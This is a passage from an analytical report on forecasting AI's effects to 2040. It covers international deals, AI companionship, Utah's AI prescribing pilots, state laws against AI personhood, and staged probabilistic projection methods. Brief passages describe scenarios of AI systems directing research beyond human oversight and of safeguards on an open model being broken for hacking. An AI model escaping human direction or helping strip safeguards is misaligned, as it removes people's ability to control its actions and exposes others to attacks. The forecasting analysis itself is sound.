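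*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When the two countries in the story disagree about a new training method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present. That may be true, but it addresses only whether the deal is desirable. The missing procedure is still a reason to forecast slower negotiations and an earlier breakdown.

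Smaller agreements are much more likely than the whole of Plan A. Friedman would start with crisis hotlines, shared tests for dangerous capabilities and limited access to declared data centres. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, thinks partial versions would still help, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Kokotajlo now favours domestic regulation first, followed by an invitation to China to match it. A staged projection should give each of these steps its own entry condition and probability. It should also treat laws on AI companions and AI personhood separately, because they depend on different legislatures and don't need a rival power's agreement.

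### Why policy and capability need a joint forecast

Plan A has a timing problem that appears only when its policy dates are compared with capability forecasts. Its deal begins in 2029, under a new president, but Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. His forecast therefore implies about an even chance that this automation, which the deal is meant to prevent, happens before anyone proposes the deal.

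Alarming capabilities also make strict policy more likely. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of automating its own research by 2030, and the chance of a treaty is 20% if it does and 4% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a treaty is then 12%. The chance of both automation and a treaty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, but a forecaster who treats the two as independent would put it at 0.5 × 0.12 = 6%. Policy also affects capabilities, since a treaty signed early enough would delay the automation.

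Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then by the end of 2040 a training run at a limit set today could do what now takes about 4.8 million (3¹⁴) times as much compute. At 50% a year, the multiple would be about 290. The limit would also slow the experiments that produce better algorithms, so the true figure is hard to estimate. Astral Codex Ten warns that once people can train dangerous AI on a university's hardware, no inspection regime will find it all.

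A deal that fails may also leave AI progressing faster than if there had never been one. Plan A holds back software while companies keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365/5² days) and less than a day in 2040 (365/5⁴ days).

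As a safeguard, each country would destroy the other's data centres, or its own, if the deal collapsed. Davidson doubts that leaders would go through with it, because they would be wrecking most of their own economy and might still lose the race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, replies that speed isn't the only source of danger, since researchers would have spent the intervening years learning how to align AI. Both arguments mean that a projection needs a separate capability forecast for the period after a collapse, rather than treating it as a return to the world before the deal. That forecast should account for more computing power, better safety research and possibly only weeks in which to respond.

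## Projecting companionship, delegated decisions and legal standing

Statistical offices count jobs and businesses every month, but not the people who confide in an AI or let one act for them without asking first. The few surveys on these subjects are recent and define their terms differently. Forecasts of companionship, delegation and legal standing therefore need wide ranges, and each needs an indicator that can be measured the same way every year until 2040.

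### Daily companionship

LEAP forecasts that the share of US adults who use AI for companionship at least once a day will rise from 6% in 2025 to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute worded the question so that companionship includes emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships.

Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how many people use AI for companionship. In a poll, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) classed 27% of US adults as companion users. Shimabukuro (2026) contrasts this with a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which far fewer used chatbots for support or company.

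| Source | What counts | How often | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's starting figure | Companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships | Daily | 6% |
| Pew | Emotional support or advice | At all | 10% |
| Pew | Companionship | At all | 4% |
| Elon University | Any of seven uses | At all | 27% |

One of the seven uses in the Elon poll is amusing oneself. Shimabukuro objects that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about a cat would then count, and that the center didn't report how many people qualified on amusement alone. LEAP's 6% is also hard to reconcile with Pew's results. Between 10% and 14% of adults use chatbots for at least one of Pew's two purposes. To reach 6%, roughly half of them would have to do so every day, unless "social interaction" adds many more people.

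The 2030 forecast depends heavily on the starting level. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, growing from 6% in 2025 to 15% in 2030 requires a speed k of 0.20 a year, well below the smartphone's 0.33. If the true share in 2025 was 3%, reaching 15% by 2030 requires a speed of 0.35, slightly above the smartphone's.

LEAP's experts also expect growth to slow after 2030. If the growth rate k stayed at 0.20, 57% of adults would be daily users by 2040, almost twice the 30% forecast. A single S-curve through 6%, 15% and 30% levels off at about 32%, so the median forecasts are consistent with about two thirds of adults never becoming daily users. However, the experts answered separate questions for each year and may not have had a ceiling in mind.

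Companion use could rise as younger adults replace older ones. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's poll found that 36–38% of adults under 50 used companions, compared with 14–17% of older adults. If people keep their present habits as they age, and new adults behave like today's young adults, overall use would rise from 27% in the poll to only about 31% by 2040. A fivefold increase in daily use would therefore require many people to start using companions, or to go from occasional to daily use.

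The fate of one provider is weak evidence about this trend. Character.AI, a companion service once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform and that the service would keep running. Elon's researchers surveyed users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so counting only companion-app customers would miss much of the use.

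Forecasts of how AI companionship will affect people are weaker still. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. These percentages show how many respondents hold that view, not how likely the outcome is. There is no agreed measure that could settle the question. Time-use surveys record how long Americans spend socialising, but that time was already falling before chatbots existed.

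The best indicator of companionship is the share of US adults who say they use AI at least once a day for the purposes in LEAP's question. One organisation should ask that question each year in the same words and report use for amusement separately.

### What an AI may do before anyone approves it

Delegation is easier to define, because a forecaster can record whether a person must approve a given kind of decision first, reviews it afterwards, or checks only a sample. A year-long pilot in Utah, which ends on 5 October 2027, is designed to move through all three arrangements. In the pilot, Nolla Health's AI looks at photographs and medical answers from adults with acne and chooses among approved skin treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe cases.

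ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the company's plan differently from the official account in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Company's account | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
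| Review afterwards | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review them weekly |
| Sampling | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly |

The biggest change comes when the approval stage ends, because a wrong prescription can then reach a patient before a physician sees it. By that point, the state requires physicians to have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. The AI must also have missed no "hard stops", rules that block a prescription in cases such as pregnancy.

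A hundred patients would be too few to test this well. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. A system with a true rate of 96% would score at least 95 out of 100 about 79% of the time, but one with a true rate of 92% would still reach that score 18% of the time. The test is weaker for rare errors, because few acne patients will trigger a hard stop. Even if the AI missed none in 100 cases that should trigger one, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate would miss none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

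Progress through the stages may be slow. Utah's first such pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months after launch, every renewal still needed approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then, but no robust evidence of benefits. The state has since raised the requirement from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 within each group of drugs.

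Doctors have also resisted. By July, Utah's medical board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state still approved Nolla and two more health pilots by October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

Even in the sampling stage, the state would delegate prescribing but not responsibility for it. Every prescription carries a physician's licence number, and patients keep the right to sue. A severe adverse event would also return the pilot to full physician review. An entry condition based on this kind of delegation should therefore require the delegation to last, perhaps for a year.

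Utah's pilots can run for 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, so Nolla's must end by October 2029 unless the legislature or the licensing agency changes the underlying rule. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, adds that Utah can't waive federal law, and asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. A forecast of permanent AI prescribing has to include both the state's decision on the rule and the federal decision on review.

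Nurse practitioners offer a rough precedent for how quickly US states might let AI prescribe without a doctor's supervision. The profession began in 1965, and a little over half of states now let its members do this. At the same average pace, about six states would let AI do it by the end of 2040. AI companies may lobby harder than nurses did, but they also have to persuade lawmakers to trust software.

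Consumers can delegate much sooner, because they don't need a licensing board's permission. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts that users connect. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that over 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is roughly 3% of adults in the two countries.

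An account gives someone access to an agent but doesn't show how much they delegate to it. One person may approve every email that Muse drafts, while another lets it pay bills without asking. Measuring delegation would require OpenAI and Meta to publish the share of purchases that their agents complete without the user's approval, and the usual spending limit.

Until they do, prescribing is a better yearly indicator because its rules are public. A projection can count the US states that let an AI issue a first prescription before any person approves it, outside a temporary pilot. In December 2026 the count is zero. This indicator covers only one profession and will probably lag well behind what people let their own agents do.

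### Laws that rule out AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems are not legal persons in the US. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to keep it that way in 12 states since 2022, and laws in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The early bills were mainly meant to deny rights to animals and the environment, and included AI almost as an afterthought. Newer ones deal with AI directly. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marriage.

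These bills pass easily when they reach a vote. Tennessee's passed 26–6 in the Senate and 93–2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94–2. Four laws in five years is 0.8 a year, which would add about 11 by the end of 2040. With only four events, the rate is very uncertain, and a 68% range is roughly 5 to 18 more laws.

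The laws against AI personhood change little today and mainly stop judges from recognising it later. None of the bills and laws that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date, so a law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, even if the reasons for it no longer apply. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

### Companies and animals as precedents

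Companies own property and pay fines without being conscious, so a legislature could give AI similar standing without deciding whether it has feelings. AI Frontiers cites the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that courts could hold advanced AI accountable more easily if it could own property and make contracts. An AI that could lose property or contracts might have a reason to obey the law.

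The analogy with companies is limited because fines influence a company through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders, and nobody knows whether an AI would respond the same way. A developer could also copy an AI millions of times and, if each copy were a person with a vote, use the copies to decide an election. Giving AI systems property rights without voting rights would avoid that problem, but they could still accumulate wealth.

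Historically, legal standing seems to come when it is useful to people with influence. England chartered the East India Company in 1600, but Britain didn't let investors form companies by simple registration until 1844. AI developers might want personhood for their systems to escape liability, which the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill says he wants to prevent. They may not need personhood, though. According to AI Frontiers, the state laws don't address whether AI agents could run a corporation, which would already be a legal person.

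Animals are a better precedent for protection from harm. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and has since extended protection to many other animals. It now has a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the science changes. But British law still treats animals as property, and it allows profitable uses such as farming. If AI followed this precedent, it would get limited protections long before it could own anything.

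The company and animal precedents both imply about a 6% chance of full legal personhood in any 14-year period. For companies, this assumes that moving from special charters to general recognition takes 244 years on average. Animals have not become legal persons in the 204 years since the cattle law, so Laplace's rule gives 14 / (204 + 14 + 1). Both estimates are for one country. AI is changing faster than companies or animals did, which may make recognition more likely, but the recent state laws all go against it.

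Better evidence about AI might not change many legislators' minds. The sponsor of an Ohio bill based his certainty on the belief that only humans bear God's image. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. A forecaster who expects greater intelligence to lead to legal standing is probably wrong about the cause.

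### Forecasts of digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when a computer system would first have subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a person's. The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

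That bias may not have affected the dates much. In a larger survey that Caviola and Saad cite, AI researchers and the US public both gave a median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience. The Regulatory Review reports that the 582 researchers put the chance within a decade at 25–30%. Caviola and Saad's experts gave similar dates for a more demanding event, so they were still somewhat more confident. The agreement between the surveys is weak support for the dates anyway, because there is no accepted test for subjective experience and nobody can score the forecasts.

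Caviola and Saad's figures also can't be combined with LEAP's dates for AGI without adjustment. Most of their experts (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so a 40% chance of digital minds by 2040 implies a chance of AGI by then of about 40% or more. LEAP's answers give about 22%. A forecaster who uses LEAP's figure should lower the chance of digital minds to match, or explain how they could arrive before AGI.

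Public belief about AI sentience could change before any digital mind exists, and surveys can at least measure it. The Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five said that some AI systems were already sentient. In the Elon poll, 43% of companion users felt that the technology understood them as a person, but this doesn't mean they think it has feelings.

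The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one. They expected moderate support for basic protection from harm, but little for full civil rights. The full ten years fit before the end of 2040 only if the first digital mind arrives by 2030, which the experts thought 20% likely. Most of the public reaction they described would therefore come after the projection ends in 2040.

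The most practical yearly indicator of legal standing is the number of US states with a law against AI personhood, which was four in September 2026. Forecasters should also record repeals and exceptions. For example, a state that let AI systems hold money to pay for the harm they cause would have taken a first step towards legal standing without settling whether they are conscious.

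## Joining the parts into stages, with a worked projection

Capability, adoption, jobs and laws affect one another, so a forecaster can't work out how likely a particular future is from separate projections of each. To join the projections, the forecaster chooses stages, works out what depends on what, assigns and combines conditional probabilities, checks the result for contradictions and publishes checkpoints.

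### Choosing the stages

Many scenarios divide the future by the calendar. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has chapter titles such as "Early 2026" and "January 2027", so a one-year delay gives every later chapter the wrong date, even if the events still happen in the same order. A workshop template called *[Your name]’s AGI scenario* uses only two stages, before and after the first AGI. The writer chooses the year of the first AGI and can change it later while keeping the rest of the story. But the first AGI is then the only event that separates the stages, and jobs or laws could change a lot before anyone builds it.

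Giving each subject its own stages is safer, because the subjects could reach the later stages years apart and in almost any order. All four subjects in this table are still in their first stage in December 2026.

| Subject | Second stage begins when | Third stage begins when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR reports a 50% time horizon of a work-month (167 hours) | An outside audit finds that AI has run a leading company's research for three months without human direction |
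| Adoption | Half of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau | AI assists a quarter of US work hours |
| Jobs | Participation at ages 25–54 stays 3 points below its 2026 level for two years outside a recession | Overall participation falls below 55% |
| Delegated decisions | One US state permanently lets AI issue first prescriptions before anyone approves them | Ten states do |

The Centre for Future Generations offers more thresholds that could serve as entry conditions, though some are much easier to check than others. One is a model that the public can download and that was trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Anyone can check this one if the developer discloses the figure. Another is AI that could triple the speed of AI research, whether or not a company uses it that way, but outsiders can't observe an ability that nobody uses. A third is misuse of AI that changes an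 election result by more than 3%, and it would be very hard to prove that AI caused the change.

### Working out what depends on what

The next step is to draw an arrow from each quantity to the ones it influences. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar when it chose nine parameters that were in the middle of the causal chain and as independent of one another as possible. It left out job loss because that depends largely on how autonomous AI is. It also left out a public backlash, defined as more than 70% of Americans, Europeans and Chinese wanting to shut down AI progress, because a backlash would mainly make a treaty or a halt more likely.

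In a projection of people and AGI, capability affects adoption, adoption affects jobs, job losses affect laws, and laws affect capability. Nobody can calculate probabilities around this loop directly, but adding dates removes the loop because each event then affects only later ones. For example, job losses in 2030 can influence a law in 2032, which can slow AI in 2034.

Each arrow then needs a conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a 60% chance of heavy use across the economy by 2040. The forecaster puts the chance of a large fall in employment at 60% with heavy use and 10% without it. The overall chance of a large fall on the rapid path is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

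Two quantities can also move together because they share a cause. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that if AI takes over coding soon, this suggests that getting there took less compute and research than people feared, so later steps will probably need less too. A forecaster who simulates both stages should therefore draw one value for how hard AI progress is and use it in both.

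Forecasters also can't add up the medians of successive stages to get the median for the total. Lifland's median date for top-expert AI was about three years after his median for an Automated Coder, yet his median for the time between the two was about 1.25 years. Suppose each of two stages has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. Each stage's median is one year, so the medians add up to two. But if the stages are independent, the chance that both are short is 36%, and the median total is 11 years. If a short first stage always meant a short second stage, the median total would be two years.

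### What detail costs

A story that needs eight independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of coming true.

Dependence between the steps can greatly change the chance that all eight happen. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress is easy and each step is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it is hard and each step is 35% likely. Each step is still 80% likely overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80), but the chance of all eight is now 0.75 × 0.95⁸ + 0.25 × 0.35⁸, or about 50%. It could be as high as 80% if the steps always succeeded or failed together. It could also be zero, because the eight 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%, so at least one step could fail in every possible future. For example, a strict limit on training in 2029 and fully automated research in 2030 might each be fairly likely, but they would be unlikely to happen together.

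People tend to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though adding an event can't make the whole story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and one reason is easier to imagine than all the other ways a break could happen.

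Scenarios about AI seem likelier to readers than they are, because each chapter explains the next. One remedy is to write down the probability of each step before writing the story. Another is to write a second story that reaches the same outcome by a different route, which helps the forecaster remember that the outcome is likelier than either story.

### A worked projection

This example estimates the chance that US labour force participation will be below 55% at the end of 2040, compared with about 62% now. All its probabilities are illustrative. It uses the slow, moderate and rapid paths to 2030 from the Chicago Fed survey, and at first assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

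| Path to 2030 | Probability of path | Chance of participation below 55% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 45% | 20% | 9.0% |
| Rapid | 30% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 23.5% |

The economists in the survey gave the rapid path a 14% chance. The example uses 30% because the economists answered before most of 2026's advances, and because AI has already met parts of the slow path's description in software and mathematics. The rapid path also requires capable robots, which is a reason not to set the figure higher.

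The 40% comes from the survey. Karger and colleagues report that, on the rapid path, the economists' combined forecasts have a 10th percentile for participation of 53.1% in 2030 and 44.8% in 2050. Straight lines between the two years give a median of about 57% at the end of 2040 and a 10th percentile of about 48.5%. Assuming a bell curve, the chance that participation is below 55% is 39%. The 10% and 20% are judgment, because respondents gave ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid path.

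To find out which input matters most, a forecaster can vary each one across the range that informed people might defend. In this projection, when the chance of the rapid path changes, the chances of the other two paths stay in the same ratio to each other.

| Input | Range tried | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of job loss on the rapid path | 15% to 80% | 16% to 36% | 20 points |
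| Probability of the rapid path | 10% to 60% | 19% to 31% | 12 points |
| Chance of job loss on the moderate path | 10% to 35% | 19% to 30% | 11 points |
| Chance of job loss on the slow path | 5% to 20% | 22% to 26% | 4 points |

The biggest uncertainty is what rapid progress would do to employment, which fits the Chicago Fed study's finding that economists disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress. This ranking depends on the range given to each estimate. A one-point change in the chance of job loss on the moderate path changes the projection more than a one-point change in any other estimate, because the moderate path is the most likely.

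Varying one input at a time also doesn't show how the inputs combine. If the chance of job loss on the rapid path is 80% instead of 40%, raising the probability of that path from 10% to 60% increases the total chance of job loss from 23% to 55%. The pace of AI progress therefore affects the forecast much more for someone who expects capable AI to replace workers than for someone who expects slow adoption.

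### The same projection with a slowdown

Now suppose that around 2030 governments impose binding limits that hold AI near its 2030 level until the end of 2040. AI would still spread. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at its mid-2026 level, it would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. The example assumes that a freeze halves the chance of job loss on each path, and that governments are more likely to act if progress is alarming.

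| Path | Chance of a freeze | Job loss without a freeze | Job loss with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Rapid | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The overall chance of a freeze is 14.5%. This is probably too high, given how few comparable agreements have both started on time and lasted. Including a possible freeze lowers the chance that participation will be below 55%, from 23.5% to about 21%.

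If governments imposed a freeze regardless of how fast AI was progressing, the chance would be about 12%. If a forecaster in 2031 learns only that there is a freeze, the chance is about 16%, because governments probably imposed it in response to rapid progress. A forecaster should use the 12% when advising a government on whether to slow AI and the 16% when interpreting news of a freeze.

The capability level at which AI stops improving matters even more. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, AI keeps improving until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, and most paid work has already disappeared by then. If the slowdown in this example worked like Plan A, with a 95% chance of participation below 55%, the overall figure would rise to 33%. The assumption that a slowdown protects jobs could therefore be completely wrong. An entry condition for a slowdown should specify the highest AI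 capability the slowdown allows as well as its start date.

### What the stages look like on each path

The table describes the paths at three dates, but each stage begins when its conditions are met. The range for businesses in 2028 comes from the S-curves fitted to Census Bureau data. The figures for work hours are interpolated between Karger and colleagues' median forecasts for 2030 and 2050.

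| Path | End of 2028 | End of 2032 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Agents finish week-long software tasks but need checking elsewhere; 36–49% of businesses use AI | AI assists about 10% of work hours; robots do a few chores in some homes | AI assists about 17% of work hours; participation is near 60%, mainly because of ageing |
| Moderate | Agents finish month-long software tasks; business use is about the same | AI assists about 17% of work hours; robotaxis are common where cities permit them | AI assists about 30% of work hours; participation is just below 60%; some states let AI prescribe |
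| Rapid | AI does most of the research at one or more companies; business use is near the top of the range | AI assists about 29% of work hours; employers hire far fewer office workers | AI assists about 44% of work hours; participation is near 57%, but could be below 49% |
| Deliberate slowdown | The same as on the path it will interrupt | Governments enforce limits while businesses adopt existing models | Anything from the moderate path to almost no paid work |
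| Basis | Mostly measured trends | Survey medians and guesses about automated research | Mostly judgment |

The slow path's figure for work hours already looks too low. The AI-assisted share of work hours has recently grown by about 1.3 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would pass 10% in early 2029. This may mean use can grow quickly even if capability doesn't.

Politics could still change quickly if AI progress is slow. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an openly released model. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to attack small companies and local governments. The US, the EU and China then quickly pass matching laws against publishing large models. The centre doesn't claim this ending is likely, but the scenario shows why a projection needs a reason to pair slow AI progress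 with slow legal change.

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project marked where its evidence became weaker. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extended trends in compute, algorithms and benchmarks. For 2027, when AI speeds up its own development in the story, it thought events could plausibly go up to about five times faster or slower, so the developments it placed in that year could take anywhere from 2.4 months to five years. From October 2027, it was guessing at the strategy of AI systems more capable than the best people in most fields, which it compared to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

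A projection to 2040 needs similar labels, but when it must start relying on judgment instead of evidence depends more on events than on dates. On the slow path, today's adoption trends may remain useful into the early 2030s. On the rapid path, they could stop being useful in 2028, because nobody has data from a time when AI ran its own research.

### Checking for contradictions

Some checks are simple. The probabilities of the paths must add up to 100%, and a milestone can't be more likely than an earlier one it requires. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one.

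Ranges can also contradict each other in less obvious ways. Suppose someone gives the rapid path a 30% chance, and their forecast for participation has a standard deviation of 8 points on that path but only 4 points overall. The rapid path alone contributes at least 0.3 × 8² = 19.2 to the overall variance, which is more than the total of 4² = 16, so no forecast for the other paths can make these numbers fit. Karger and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in 11–21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, though some may have come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers. They also contacted respondents whose answers had failed simpler checks and let them revise.

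A forecaster can also compare the total with an estimate made another way. The worked projection gives a 19% chance of participation below 55% when it uses the economists' own probabilities for the three paths. The economists' overall forecasts, interpolated to the end of 2040, have a median of about 59.5% and a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, which implies a chance of about 21%. Both figures come from the same survey, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

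Checks can also exclude combinations that are possible. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was a multilateral agreement. It defined a narrow lead as an American developer being less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, so a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would meet both definitions. Giving an odd combination a 1% chance is safer than deleting it.

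### Publishing checkpoints

A checkpoint needs exact wording, a date, a source that will settle it, and a rule for what happens if that source disappears. The probabilities here are illustrative.

| Checkpoint | Settled by | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All six companies in the White House accord publicly name an outside auditor by the end of 2026 | Company statements | 40% |
| METR reports a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027 | METR | 53% |
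| At least 35% of businesses use AI in the last survey of 2027 | Census Bureau | 50% |
| At least six US states have a law against AI personhood at the end of 2028 | State statutes | 48% |
| At least one US state permanently lets AI issue first prescriptions before anyone approves them by the end of 2028 | State rules | 15% |
| Participation at ages 25–54 averages at least 3 points less in 2028 than in 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 4% |

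The 48% comes from the recent rate of 0.8 laws a year, or an expected 1.6 new laws in two years. If laws arrive independently at that rate, the chance of at least two more in that time is 1 − e^(−1.6) × (1 + 1.6), or 48%. This checkpoint tests the forecaster's calibration but provides little evidence about which capability path the world is on. The METR checkpoint is useful for both purposes.

A calibrated forecaster should expect an average Brier score equal to the average of p(1 − p). That is about 0.19 for these six forecasts, compared with 0.25 for giving each one 50%. If the questions are independent, luck would typically move the score by about 0.05 in either direction, so six questions are too few to show much skill. With 60 questions of similar difficulty, luck would typically move the average by less than 0.02.

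### Updating after a checkpoint

Before the METR result arrives, the forecaster should write down how likely each possible result would be on each path. Once the result is known, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each path's probability by the likelihood of that result on that path, then dividing by the sum of these products across all paths.

| Path | Probability before | Chance of at least 167 hours | Product | Probability after |
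|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 15% | 3.75% | 7% |
| Moderate | 45% | 50% | 22.5% | 42% |
| Rapid | 30% | 90% | 27% | 51% |

The products add up to about 53%, which is the checkpoint's forecast. If METR reports a horizon of at least 167 hours, the forecast scores (0.53 − 1)², or about 0.22, and the new path probabilities raise the chance of participation below 55% from 23.5% to 29%. If METR doesn't report such a horizon, the probability of the rapid path falls to 6% and the chance of participation below 55% falls to 17%. The average of 29% and 17%, weighted by the chance of each result, is again 23.5%. If it were different, the forecaster would already expect to revise the forecast in a particular direction and should do so now.

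Two checkpoints often share evidence. A long time horizon and a high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index could come from the same new model, so updating fully on both would count that model twice. The forecaster should ask how surprising the index score would be to someone who already knew the time horizon.

Forecasters can practise this kind of updating on someone else's scenario. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes an exercise in which each participant wrote a five-stage scenario ending in superintelligence. Participants then discussed questions such as what their own median date for superintelligence would be if a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage. Their answers show which events would change their forecasts. If none of the early stages would, the scenario needs better checkpoints.

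### When an observation falls far outside the range

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the paths a forecaster has listed. If all the paths are wrong, the least wrong one will still end up with the most probability, possibly close to 100%.

A simple safeguard is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the forecaster gives this 5%, and METR then reports a time horizon of more than 2,000 hours by the end of 2027. That result had a 1% chance under the three listed paths together, and the forecaster estimates it would have a 20% chance if the model were missing something important. The probability of "something else" then rises from 5% to about 51% (0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01)), and the forecaster should build a new model instead of adjusting the old one.

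The first step is to check whether a change in measurement explains the surprising number. METR has changed its tasks and the Census Bureau has changed its question, and either kind of change can look like a sudden break in a trend. If measurement doesn't explain the surprise, the forecaster should widen the ranges for everything that depends on the failed part of the model. Keeping only the simulation runs that match the surprise is quicker, and the AI Futures Project used this as one of several methods after METR's assessment of Anthropic. But when few runs remain, the result depends on the extreme ends of the model's assumptions, which modelers usually consider least carefully.

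Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster of ten independent quantities has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one fall outside its 90% range (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so one miss isn't enough reason to rebuild the model. Deciding in advance when to rebuild helps prevent both overreaction and excuses. For example, a forecaster could rebuild after any result they gave less than a 1% chance, or after three misses in the same direction.

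### How two groups built their scenarios

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story was not aimed at any particular ending. In the first ending to be finished, the race continues, and a more hopeful alternative was then written from almost the same starting point.

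This method is good for finding gaps in a causal chain. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months and things still go well, but they struggled to find political events that made it believable. With a list of yes-or-no parameters, they might have chosen that combination without noticing how much had to go right.

The Centre for Future Generations started with parameters and then wrote its stories, with feedback from 20 outside experts. It excluded people who worked directly in the AI industry, to avoid commercial influence. The centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the final scenario includes both endings. This approach covers many more futures, but reducing each parameter to a yes or no discards amounts and timing. For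 example, AI research that runs 2.9 times as fast counts as a no, while 3.1 times as fast counts as a yes.

A staged projection can borrow from both. The parameters help to choose the paths, and writing each path period by period tests whether its events can follow from one another. The numerical forecasts should be finished before the story is written. *AI 2027* completed its timelines and takeoff forecasts late in the project, and Lifland said that by then it would have been a lot of work to move the story by a year or two.

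### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

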